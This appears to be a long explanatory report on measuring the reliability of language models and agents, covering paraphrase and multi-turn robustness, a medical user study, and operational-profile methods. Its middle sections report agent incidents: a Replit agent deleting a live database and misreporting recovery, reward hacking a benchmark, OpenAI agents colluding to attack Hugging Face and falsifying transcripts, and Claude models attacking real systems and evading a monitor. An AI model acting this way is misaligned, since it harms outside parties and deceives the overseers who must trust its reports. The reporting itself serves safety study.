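More recently, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, then divided each agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the originals. For example, an agent that solves 80 per cent of the original tasks and 68 per cent of the reworded ones scores 0.85. The 15 agents scored between 0.76 and 0.96. These scores are averages over natural paraphrases, whereas the earlier figure of 76 points was the worst case over many formats, so comparing them can't show how much models have improved.

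The agents coped better with broken tools than with changes in wording. In a separate test, the researchers made each tool call fail with a probability of 20 per cent and sometimes let a retry succeed. Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95 per cent of their normal accuracy, compared with only two when the wording changed. A failed call usually returns an error message that an agent can respond to, but an agent gets no such warning when a paraphrase causes trouble.

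The effect of rewording also depended on the task. Most of the leading models handled paraphrases well in the airline simulation, while several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slightly different reading of a request usually leads to the same action. On an open-ended question, a slightly different reading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps then build on the result.

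Dividing one average by another also hides some of the instability. If an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks in their original wording, and only the other 50 when all 100 are reworded, the ratio is 1 even though the outcome changed on every task. A developer who wants to know whether customers with the same problem will get the same help has to compare results task by task.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

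Most benchmarks put everything the model needs into one message, but people often begin with a rough request and add details later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) simulated both situations with 15 language models and six kinds of task. Every model did worse when the details came over several turns, by 39 per cent on average.

Laban and Hayashi divide the loss in performance over a conversation into aptitude, which is roughly how well a model does in its best runs, and reliability, which is measured by how far its worst runs fall below its best. Aptitude fell somewhat, but most of the loss was in reliability. The models could still do the tasks in conversation, but their results varied much more from run to run. Once a model went wrong, it tended not to recover.

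For example, suppose a user asks for a program that calculates parking charges at €3 an hour. The user hasn't mentioned part-hours, and the model straight away writes a program that rounds every stay up to a full hour. The user then explains that the first half-hour is free, that the car park charges by the minute, and that nobody pays more than €20 a day. A model that patches its first program after each message may add the free half-hour and the daily limit but leave the rounding in place. If all the rules had come in the first message, the model would have had no old assumption to remove.

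Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models have the capability to handle conversations in which users leave things out, and that the failures come from a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them. A method aimed at this gap significantly reduced the performance losses in a range of models.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, give some support to the first half of this argument. They trained small open models, with between 3 and 14 billion weights, to answer requests given in pieces as they would answer the same requests in one message. A copy of the model that saw all the information at once served as the teacher for a copy that saw it spread over several turns. After training, the models reached 92 to 100 per cent of their performance on single messages. No stronger model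 was involved, so they already had the ability. But the training changed the models rather than how users made their requests, which suggests that answering too early is a learned habit that developers can train away, at least in small models. Chen and colleagues report that even the leading models still had the problem in May 2026.

Guessing early in a conversation isn't always a mistake. Somebody who asks for a letter to a landlord may prefer a rough draft to five questions about the lease. A guess in the final answer is harder to justify, because by then the user has supplied everything the model needs. Whether an early guess counts as a failure therefore depends on what the assessor treats as the unit of service. In Zhao's example of a billing dispute that takes several turns to resolve, an assessor has to decide where the task begins and ends, and how to count a customer who gives up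 halfway.

Long conversations can also go wrong when nobody is adding requirements. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released as a preview in 2023. Over long exchanges, its persona drifted and it produced hostile messages and declarations of love. In one widely published transcript, it tried to persuade a married man that his marriage was unhappy and that he should end it. Microsoft then capped the length of conversations, which avoided the conditions for the failure but did not fix the model. Rabanser and colleagues use metrics that compare repeated runs of fairly short tasks, and leave the growth of errors over hours or days to future work.

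### People using a model

Some failures appear only when a real person takes part. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read descriptions of everyday medical problems and decided what care the patient needed, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They also named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

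One group consulted GPT-4o, another Llama 3, and a third Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. A control group used whatever its members would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
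|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users consulting the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People consulting the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the control group. The models' advice accounted for only part of these poor results. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the wrong level of care in more than two cases out of five.

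The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions. The models mentioned at least one relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 91 to 99 per cent when they had the whole scenario. Participants often hadn't told the models enough. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the missing symptoms never came up. Even when a relevant condition had come up, participants often left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34 per cent of them relevant, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

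The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. The model correctly advised one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. This is another example of the paraphrase problem, with much higher stakes than in a benchmark. In another conversation, the model recommended part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number to somebody in the UK. Some participants asked leading questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress, which narrowed the answers they got and may also have encouraged sycophancy.

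If a system's specification is to help people choose suitable care, a conversation that ends with the wrong choice is a failure, no matter where information was lost. A software engineer could reasonably say that the model worked and the user made an error, but no one in a clinic would accept that excuse. Patients don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask questions to find out. Bean and colleagues argue that a system that advises the public needs the same skill.

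The experiment ran in autumn 2024, and current models are far more capable than the three it tested. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open whether people using them will also do better. Earlier experiments with professionals are a reason for caution. In one they cite, radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone.

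Scores on exam questions would not have predicted these failures. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model answered more than 80 per cent of the questions on a topic correctly, while fewer than 20 per cent of the people who used it got the matching scenario right.

Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for real people. They did better on average, and their results varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right level of care or all chose a wrong one. Their success on a scenario only weakly predicted how well real participants would choose the level of care, and did not predict whether they would name a relevant condition.

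This complicates research on conversations, much of which uses simulated users because they are cheap and easy to control. Laban and Hayashi's 39 per cent figure also comes from simulations. Real users might do better, since some participants in the medical study noticed a mistake and steered the model away from it. They might also do worse, because a simulated user eventually supplies every detail the task requires, and many of the people standing in for patients never did.

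## Agents that cause damage without an attacker

An agent's mistake may take effect before anyone sees it, unlike a chatbot's bad advice, which a patient can ignore. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts programming projects. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to Lemkin, it deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate the databases its agents work on from live ones.

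That remedy changes what an agent can reach, which is more dependable than giving it another instruction. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) makes the general point that telling an agent to stay out of a sensitive system is not the same as removing its credentials.

Long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. One of the runs described below had more than 2,000 actions. If an agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something harmful at each step, and the steps were independent, it would have an 86 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 2,000 steps. In practice the steps aren't independent, because each one builds on the results of the last. An agent that makes a wrong assumption at step 60 may spend the next thousand steps acting sensibly on it. Someone who reviewed those steps one by one might see only ordinary actions, such as opening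 an email account or installing a library.

### A database that stopped storing data

An agent can also finish its task, pass every test and still produce something useless. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made the database about six times faster, and the new version passed all the correctness tests, but it no longer stored data. The benchmark generated its test values from a fixed starting number, so the new version kept only that number and recalculated each value whenever a test read it. It could not have returned a street address that a customer had saved.

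Krentsel and colleagues explain such cases by separating what a test uses from what people care about. A developer or agent revises an implementation *P* until an evaluator *E*, such as a set of tests, accepts it. The evaluator judges *P* against written requirements *R*, under a model *M* of the conditions in which the program will run (here "model" doesn't mean a language model):

*E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass

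But users judge the program by their intent, *I*, in the real world, *W*. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want (*I*) and what they have written down (*R*). The model gap is the difference between the conditions a program meets in use (*W*) and those assumed in testing (*M*).

Both gaps contributed to the database's failure. Nobody had written down that it must keep whatever values its users supply, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought of this requirement. The test values were also predictable, unlike real ones. Unpredictable test values would have defeated this particular trick, but the requirement would still have been unwritten. If only the requirement had been added, the benchmark still couldn't have detected whether a value was stored or recalculated.

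Both gaps are related to older ideas in software testing. The requirement gap is the reason testers separate validation from verification. The model gap includes any mismatch between test inputs and the operational profile, as well as changes in the program's environment, such as a driver update that leaves the program with too little memory.

Krentsel and colleagues add an evaluation gap, which occurs when the evaluator accepts a program that breaks the written requirements even under the assumed conditions, usually because the tests missed a case. A formal proof can close this gap. Engineers can close all three gaps for a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers, if correct sums are all anyone wants from it. In an open and changing world, the researchers argue, nobody can certify that the requirement and model gaps are closed. People often discover a requirement only after seeing a result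 they don't want. For example, a company may realise that large refunds need human approval only after its agent has paid one.

These gaps existed long before AI agents, but agents can search for ways through them much faster than people can, learning a little more about what the evaluator rewards from each failed attempt. A human database engineer would probably also have rejected a database that stores no data, even if the requirements allowed it. Krentsel and colleagues use the term reward hacking for cases where optimisation selects a bad solution because one of the two gaps improves its score. An example is an agent that removes the safeguards against timing bugs to make a program faster, when the tests lack the workload that would expose the problem. The term does not cover a timing bug that simply slips past the tests.

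The framework is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them, because almost any failure looks afterwards like something nobody had written down or foreseen. It can still help developers decide what to repair. In the database example, if a developer corrected only the program, the next agent could still find the same shortcut.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack on a practice target. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of secret data called a "flag". OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access.

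Some of the tasks appear to have been impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another after finding a way to communicate.

The agents used an internal store of software packages as an improvised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), carried out by the evaluation organisation METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded private code. Most of the activity came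 from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. In a summary of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercially available model running with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the flags without attacking their targets. But they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way, so they looked on Hugging Face for records that might show how it scored them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not check the transcripts and would have accepted the generated flags.

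METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because an agent that already has its flag and considers its task impossible has little use for an answer key. The accounts overlap, since Greenblatt lists finding solutions among the agents' other reasons. METR's team had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied for much of the reading on AI models, which it describes as often unreliable. Its investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

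The agents' written reasoning shows they knew the attack was outside their task. They joined because they expected the group's research to be useful and were inclined to help other agents. METR also found that agents had falsified the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. Most cases were small, obvious tests of a technique, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. If an oracle relies on a transcript, the agent must not be able to alter that transcript.

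### Four incidents with Claude

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. In August, the company found a fourth incident among transcripts its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

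All four incidents happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. The same outside partner built all the exercises. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and no prompt specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

| Model | What happened in the exercise | What the model did | What Anthropic found about its reasoning |
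|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It cut off its own target by accident, and the command for giving up didn't work | Broke into an outside system and read one person's private information | It hardly ever considered that the system might be unrelated |
| Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the flag, but found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user data and deleted an account | It recognised the company as real but assumed it had permission |
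| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated system, then stopped when it recognised a real company | It tested whether the internet was real and misread the results |
| Mythos 5 | It read that a fictional employee would install a software package that didn't exist yet | Published a malicious package under that name on a public site | It explained away strong evidence that the internet was real |

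The last case was the most serious. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish the package. The account required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number, so Mythos 5 tried to find money to pay for one. The package ran on 15 outside systems before the site removed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic revised that view in its September 2026 assessment, which also blames two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, which means reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and the other is recklessness in pursuit of the task. Anthropic also concedes that it shouldn't have used what Claude wrote to make such strong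 claims about what Claude believed.

Experiments with Mythos 5 prompted much of this change. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said that the system was real after only 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic then replayed the moment when the model chose its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote that the internet might be real in about 88 per cent of these replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it acted outside its sandbox about as often as before. When told outright that the system was on the public internet, the model stopped uploading the package by the original route, but in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated site to upload it to instead.

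Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. Extra proof that the company was real made no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it interacted with the company's systems from about 69 to 23 per cent. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Two attacks on real organisations therefore had different immediate causes, so a fix for one might have no effect on the other.

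Instructions also became less effective within a few turns. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits into the Mythos 5 transcript, near the model's harmful actions. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

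In July, Anthropic found it encouraging that the internal research model had stopped by itself. But when the company replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would have a 68 per cent chance of stopping within 200 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. When the instructions let the model end a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target had gone.

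The incidents also exposed a weakness in one of Anthropic's monitors, a model that checks transcripts afterwards for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. It flagged about half of the actions when the reasoning was removed.

### Counting the kinds of failure

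Individual incidents can't show which failures are common. In 2025 Mert Cemri, also a co-author of *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, and colleagues sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 kinds in three groups. They applied this classification to more than 1,600 records of runs from seven such systems. A little over 40 per cent of the failures came from the design of the system, such as agents repeating finished steps or failing to recognise when to stop. Roughly a third were breakdowns between agents, such as one withholding information that another needed. The rest, under a quarter, were failures to check the work properly.

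The failures Cemri studied were mostly in ordinary tasks such as programming and mathematics, and the agents often cooperated too little. OpenAI's agents cooperated very effectively, but on something nobody wanted. A classification based on the earlier failures would have been little help in predicting the later ones.

During the training of Mythos 5, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to detect biased reasoning. The classifier flagged about 2 to 3 per cent of training episodes, depending on the stage, and Anthropic sorted the flagged episodes by the excuse in the model's reasoning.

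| Form of biased reasoning | Share of flagged episodes |
|---|---|
| The tests won't check this | 42.1% |
| An invented excuse for giving up | 18.6% |
| Guessing what the answer key says | 15.5% |
| Finding a loophole in the rules | 12.7% |
| Explaining away a failure | 10.5% |
| This isn't real | 0.5% |
| Justifying a breach afterwards | 0.1% |
| Arguing away a safety concern | 0.1% |

The excuse "this isn't real" accompanied the worst incident but accounted for only one in 200 flagged episodes. Developers who prioritized fixes by these counts would have left it until late. However, most of the flagged episodes were mild, and Anthropic is unsure how closely they relate to what Mythos 5 did on the real internet.

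### An offensive task without an attacker

No user tried to corrupt any of these models, but the OpenAI and Anthropic models had been instructed to attack something. The incidents therefore don't necessarily show that testing with adversarial prompts is aimed at the wrong problem. In *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 interview in CyberScoop, Matt Fredrikson, who runs the red-teaming company Gray Swan AI, points out that the recent escapes happened in tests of cybersecurity ability, with the guardrails off, and not in safety tests. His company sells adversarial testing, but both developers' accounts match his on the facts.

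The normal safeguards would probably have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that adding the system prompt and surrounding software of its commercial products could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Anthropic's filters against cyberattacks would have blocked the three incidents it tested them on. The filters triggered almost immediately, probably because the instructions described an attack, so this result is little evidence of whether they would help when an agent oversteps during an innocent task.

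Agents have overstepped during innocent tasks too. OpenAI traced the message board back to training runs in May. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it couldn't open, and it tried to get around the network restrictions. Another needed a missing protein file and left a note asking other agents to upload it. In another case, the instructions required a social media post to show a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time directly, and training rewarded it for doing so.

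Anthropic thinks behaviour like that in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Its experiments only partly support this. It gave eight models simulated jobs in software engineering, data work and system administration that they couldn't finish without testing or breaking the limits of their sandbox. Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross those limits in 70 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 per cent and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none. How much this matters to customers depends on how often real tasks are impossible in this way, which Anthropic doesn't know.

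A sealed test environment would have prevented the four Claude incidents, but it wouldn't remove the behaviour behind them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

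Adversarial testing can find some failures of this kind if testers give the model tools. Fredrikson cites AgentHarm, a benchmark in which models refused harmful requests in text but complied once they could act. That benchmark still involves a malicious user. In the Claude incidents, the trigger was a legitimate instruction combined with a broken or misleading exercise, which a library of malicious requests would be unlikely to contain.

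Afterwards, Anthropic recreated the situation in its automated red-teaming system, in which another model simulates the environment and tries to provoke misbehaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the models correctly treated the situation as at least partly fake, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. Still, red-teaming could provoke the behaviour once somebody had thought of the scenario. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model on a security exercise that had no solution within its limits and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

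## Reliability as the chance of failure in intended use

Software reliability engineers estimate how often a system will fail in use from how often each kind of request arrives and how often the system fails on it. A company that wants to offer its customers a language model can't estimate this from a handful of incidents.

Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, recommended this approach because nobody can test every input to a sizeable program. Before testing, a team defines what counts as a significant failure, sets an acceptable failure rate and specifies the operational profile, which lists the program's inputs and their relative frequencies. It then picks test cases in those proportions and keeps testing until the results show with enough confidence that the program meets the target. The team may then be able to claim, for example, a 99.5 per cent chance of 1,000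 hours of processor time without a failure, though it can't promise that the program will never fail.

### The failure probability

Let *Q*(*x*) be the probability that the next request is *x*, and let *F*(*x*) be 1 if the program fails on *x* and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of failure on the next request is a sum over all possible requests:

*p* = Σ *Q*(*x*) × *F*(*x*)

For a program that always gives the same answer to the same input, *p* is the sum of the probabilities of the requests on which it fails. The faulty calculator has a tiny *p* in the corner shop but could have a much larger one in a bank.

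A language model's answers vary, so the 0 or 1 has to become a probability. If *f*(*x*) is the chance that the model's answer to *x* is a failure, then

*p* = Σ *Q*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

A request on which the model fails one time in ten now adds a tenth of its own probability to the total.

Suppose two shops use the same support bot, which fails on 0.2 per cent of routine questions and 8 per cent of refund disputes. At a stationery shop, 95 per cent of requests are routine and 5 per cent are disputes, so the failure probability is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 8% = 0.59 per cent. A clothing shop gets many more returns, so its mix is 60 to 40 and its failure probability is 3.32 per cent. If requests are independent and the bot and the mix stay the same, the chance of *n* requests in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure probability.

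| Requests | Routine / disputes | Failure probability | Chance of 100 requests without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationery shop | 95 / 5 | 0.59% | 55% |
| Clothing shop | 60 / 40 | 3.32% | 3.4% |
| Evenly split test set | 50 / 50 | 4.1% | 1.5% |

The test set gives the wrong failure rate for both shops, and it can also lead a shop to choose the wrong bot. Suppose a rival bot fails on 1 per cent of routine questions and 6 per cent of disputes. It has a lower failure rate on the evenly split test, at 3.5 per cent, and would have a slightly lower one at the clothing shop, at 3.0 per cent. But it would more than double the stationery shop's failure rate, to 1.25 per cent.

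The profile also helps a developer decide what to repair. Disputes make up a twentieth of the stationery shop's requests but cause about two-thirds of its failures. Halving the failure rate on disputes would reduce the shop's overall failure rate to 0.39 per cent, slightly lower than it would be if every failure on routine questions were removed.

### Correcting an unrepresentative test

A test doesn't have to match the operational profile if the tester knows how the two differ. Suppose the developer runs 500 routine questions and 500 disputes, and the bot fails on 1 routine question and 40 disputes. The raw result is 41 failures in 1,000, or 4.1 per cent. To estimate the stationery shop's rate, the developer counts each routine test 1.9 times (0.95 ÷ 0.5) and each dispute 0.1 times (0.05 ÷ 0.5). The weighted number of failures is 1 × 1.9 + 40 × 0.1 = 5.9 in 1,000, which recovers the 0.59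 per cent.

This is a simple case of importance sampling. As Zhao says, it lets a team test failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and still get an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, if the sampling assumptions hold.

The estimate is less precise than it looks. Nearly all of the stationery shop's requests are routine questions, and one failure in 500 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.005 to 1.1 per cent. Even no failures in 500 would be compatible with a rate of about 0.6 per cent.

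Weights also can't make up for missing tests. If some customers write in Welsh but none of the tests are in Welsh, the developer has no Welsh results to reweight. The 500 test disputes must also resemble real ones. If testers made them as confusing as possible, the bot's 8 per cent failure rate applies to confusing disputes, and changing the weight given to disputes as a whole won't correct it. Adversarial prompts pose the same problem, because usually nobody knows how likely an ordinary customer is to send one.

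Musa and Ackerman used a cruder correction. Testers avoid repeating themselves, so they encounter failures faster than users do. In one project the researchers estimated this "testing compression" at a factor of two, so they expected the failure rate in operation to be half the rate measured in testing. A single factor is safe to use only if testing speeds up frequent and rare failures about equally.

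### Finding faults and measuring reliability

Fault-finding testing looks for failures so that developers can remove their causes, while operational testing samples ordinary use to estimate how often the system fails. Zhao compares fault-finding testing to driving practice, in which an instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres a learner finds hard, and operational testing to the driving test.

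The number of faults that testers find is a poor measure of reliability, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites a 1984 study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use, on average. Such a fault can still be found, because if 5,000 customers run the program, one of them will encounter it in a typical year. In Zhao's calculation, which is an illustration rather than a measurement, removing 100 of these faults prevents 100 ÷ 5,000 = 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many.

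Researchers used to compare testing methods mainly by their chance of finding at least one failure. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, asked instead how often the program would fail after developers had fixed whatever the tests found. Because the same failure can have several fixes, they avoided the word "fault" and worked with failure regions, each a set of failing inputs that some change to the program corrects. The concept of a failure region also suits learned models.

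Suppose a program has one failure region, which is repaired if a test hits it. An ordinary request falls in the region with probability *q*, and a fault-finding test with probability *d*. The chance that *T* fault-finding tests all miss the region is (1 − *d*)ᵀ, so the expected failure probability after testing is *q*(1 − *d*)ᵀ. Operational tests hit the region as often as ordinary requests do, so the expected failure probability after *T* of them is *q*(1 − *q*)ᵀ. Fault-finding therefore gives the better result exactly when *d* is greater than *q*, meaning that the testers' guesses about where the program fails hit the region more often than ordinary requests do.

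With several regions, the expected failure probability is the sum of such terms, and good guesses can be wasted on regions that add little to it. In one of Frankl and colleagues' examples, a program fails on 1.5 per cent of requests. One region accounts for 1 percentage point of this and five small ones for 0.1 points each. The developer wants to reduce the total to 1 per cent and can run only six tests.

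A skilled tester aims one test at each region, with a 50 per cent chance of hitting each small one and a 1 per cent chance of hitting the large one. This tester is 97 per cent likely to find a failure but only 4.1 per cent likely to reach the target. Someone who tries six ordinary requests is only 8.7 per cent likely to find a failure but 5.8 per cent likely to reach the target. The skilled tester still leaves a program with a lower expected failure probability, 1.24 per cent compared with 1.44 per cent. Which approach is better depends on whether the developer cares more about the average or the target.

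The better method can also change as testing continues. In another of their examples, a program has one large failure region that fault-finding tests hit easily and 19 small ones that they almost never hit. The program initially fails 29 times in 10,000 requests. After 400 tests, fault-finding has reduced the expected number of failures per 10,000 requests to 22.6, compared with 25 for operational testing. The two methods are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000 tests, operational testing has reduced the number to 7, while fault-finding remains at 19 because it has found none of the small regions.

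These examples are contrived, as the researchers say of one of them, and they don't show which situation is more common. The question was contentious at the time. Cleanroom, a development method that relied on careful design followed by operational testing, generally did without fault-finding tests, and the testing specialist Boris Beizer complained that it led to false confidence. Frankl and colleagues found that neither kind of testing is better in general. They regard fault-finding as the only realistic way to improve software that already fails very rarely, since operational tests would hardly ever trigger a failure. But fault-finding can't show how reliable the improved program is.

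Their model also assumes that a fix never introduces new failures. That is optimistic, especially for a language model, where fixing one behavior may change others. An operational test is therefore especially important after a developer has repaired a model in response to fault-finding tests.

### What gets harder with a language model

Zhao keeps the classical meaning of reliability, since a language model is still software. But each quantity in the formula is harder to justify for a language model than for conventional software.

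Suppose the stationery shop uses another model as the oracle to judge its bot's answers, and this judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 1 per cent of good answers. The measured failure rate will be about 1.58 per cent instead of 0.59 per cent, and more than 60 per cent of the flagged answers will be good. If experts check a sample of the judgements, the shop can estimate the judge's error rate and correct for it. Comparing several model judges is not enough, since they may share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

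A profile that lists "asks where a parcel is" as one request leaves out the many ways people word it. Suppose the bot fails 0.1 per cent of the time on the wordings that nine customers in ten use, and 1.1 per cent of the time on the wordings that the rest use. The true failure rate is 0.2 per cent, but a test with only the common wordings would find a rate of 0.1 per cent. Zhao therefore wants assessors to estimate how often people use each wording, not just generate paraphrases.

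The answers are also not independent, because each answer in a conversation affects what the customer writes next, and many customers may ask about the same broken delivery system. Two thousand answers can therefore contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which three models extracted official hazard statements from saved web pages about nine chemicals, with ten runs per model for each chemical. One model failed seven times on the chemicals with more than one hazard statement, and all seven failures involved the same chemical.

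The best model in the study never failed. When the researchers treated every run as independent, they estimated its failure probability at between 0.05 and 3.6 per cent, depending on their starting assumptions. When they counted each chemical only once, the range became 0.4 to 33.5 per cent. Repeating a test ten times gives good evidence of a model's consistency on that test, but little evidence of how it will perform on other chemicals.

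Use also changes over time. If the stationery shop sells a bad batch of pens and disputes rise from 5 to 20 per cent of requests, the failure probability triples to 1.76 per cent even though the bot is unchanged. The bot may also change when its supplier updates the model. Zhao cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who in 2023 found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT released only months apart. A reliability claim therefore needs a version number, a review date and a list of changes that would require a new assessment.

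Zhao illustrates such a claim with invented numbers for a billing assistant. The company will accept the assistant only if it is 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2.5 per cent of conversations contain a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice. Testing gives an estimate of 1.8 per cent with an upper bound of 2.9 per cent. The estimate is below the limit and the assistant may well be good enough, but the upper bound is above the limit. The company should therefore not accept the assistant on this evidence, and needs either more tests or a better assistant.

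### How the assumed mix of tasks changes the result

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, including Zhao, developed these ideas into a statistical method called HIP-LLM in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). They apply the classical definition of reliability and count use in tasks.

To use HIP-LLM, an assessor divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into narrower kinds of task. The assessor tests the model on each kind and weights the results by how often that kind comes up. HIP-LLM shares evidence between related kinds, so an assessor with few results on C++ can draw on results for Python. When data are scarce, the estimate depends on what the assessor believed beforehand, so HIP-LLM repeats the calculation for a range of prior beliefs and reports a range of estimates.

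The researchers tried three mixes of two reading tests. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on BoolQ but 55.2 per cent on RACE-H. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0 and 84.0 per cent on the same tests. The table shows simple weighted averages of these scores for each mix, without HIP-LLM's bands.

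| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o: success on one task | GPT-4o: ten in a row | Sonnet 4.5: success on one task | Sonnet 4.5: ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 26% | 89.4% | 33% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 4% | 86.9% | 25% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 0.5% | 84.6% | 19% |

A user who mostly asks simple yes-or-no questions would hardly notice a difference between the two models, but one who mostly asks RACE-H questions would find GPT-4o far worse. Similarly, HIP-LLM's bands for GPT-4o were well separated across the three mixes, while those for Sonnet 4.5 overlapped strongly.

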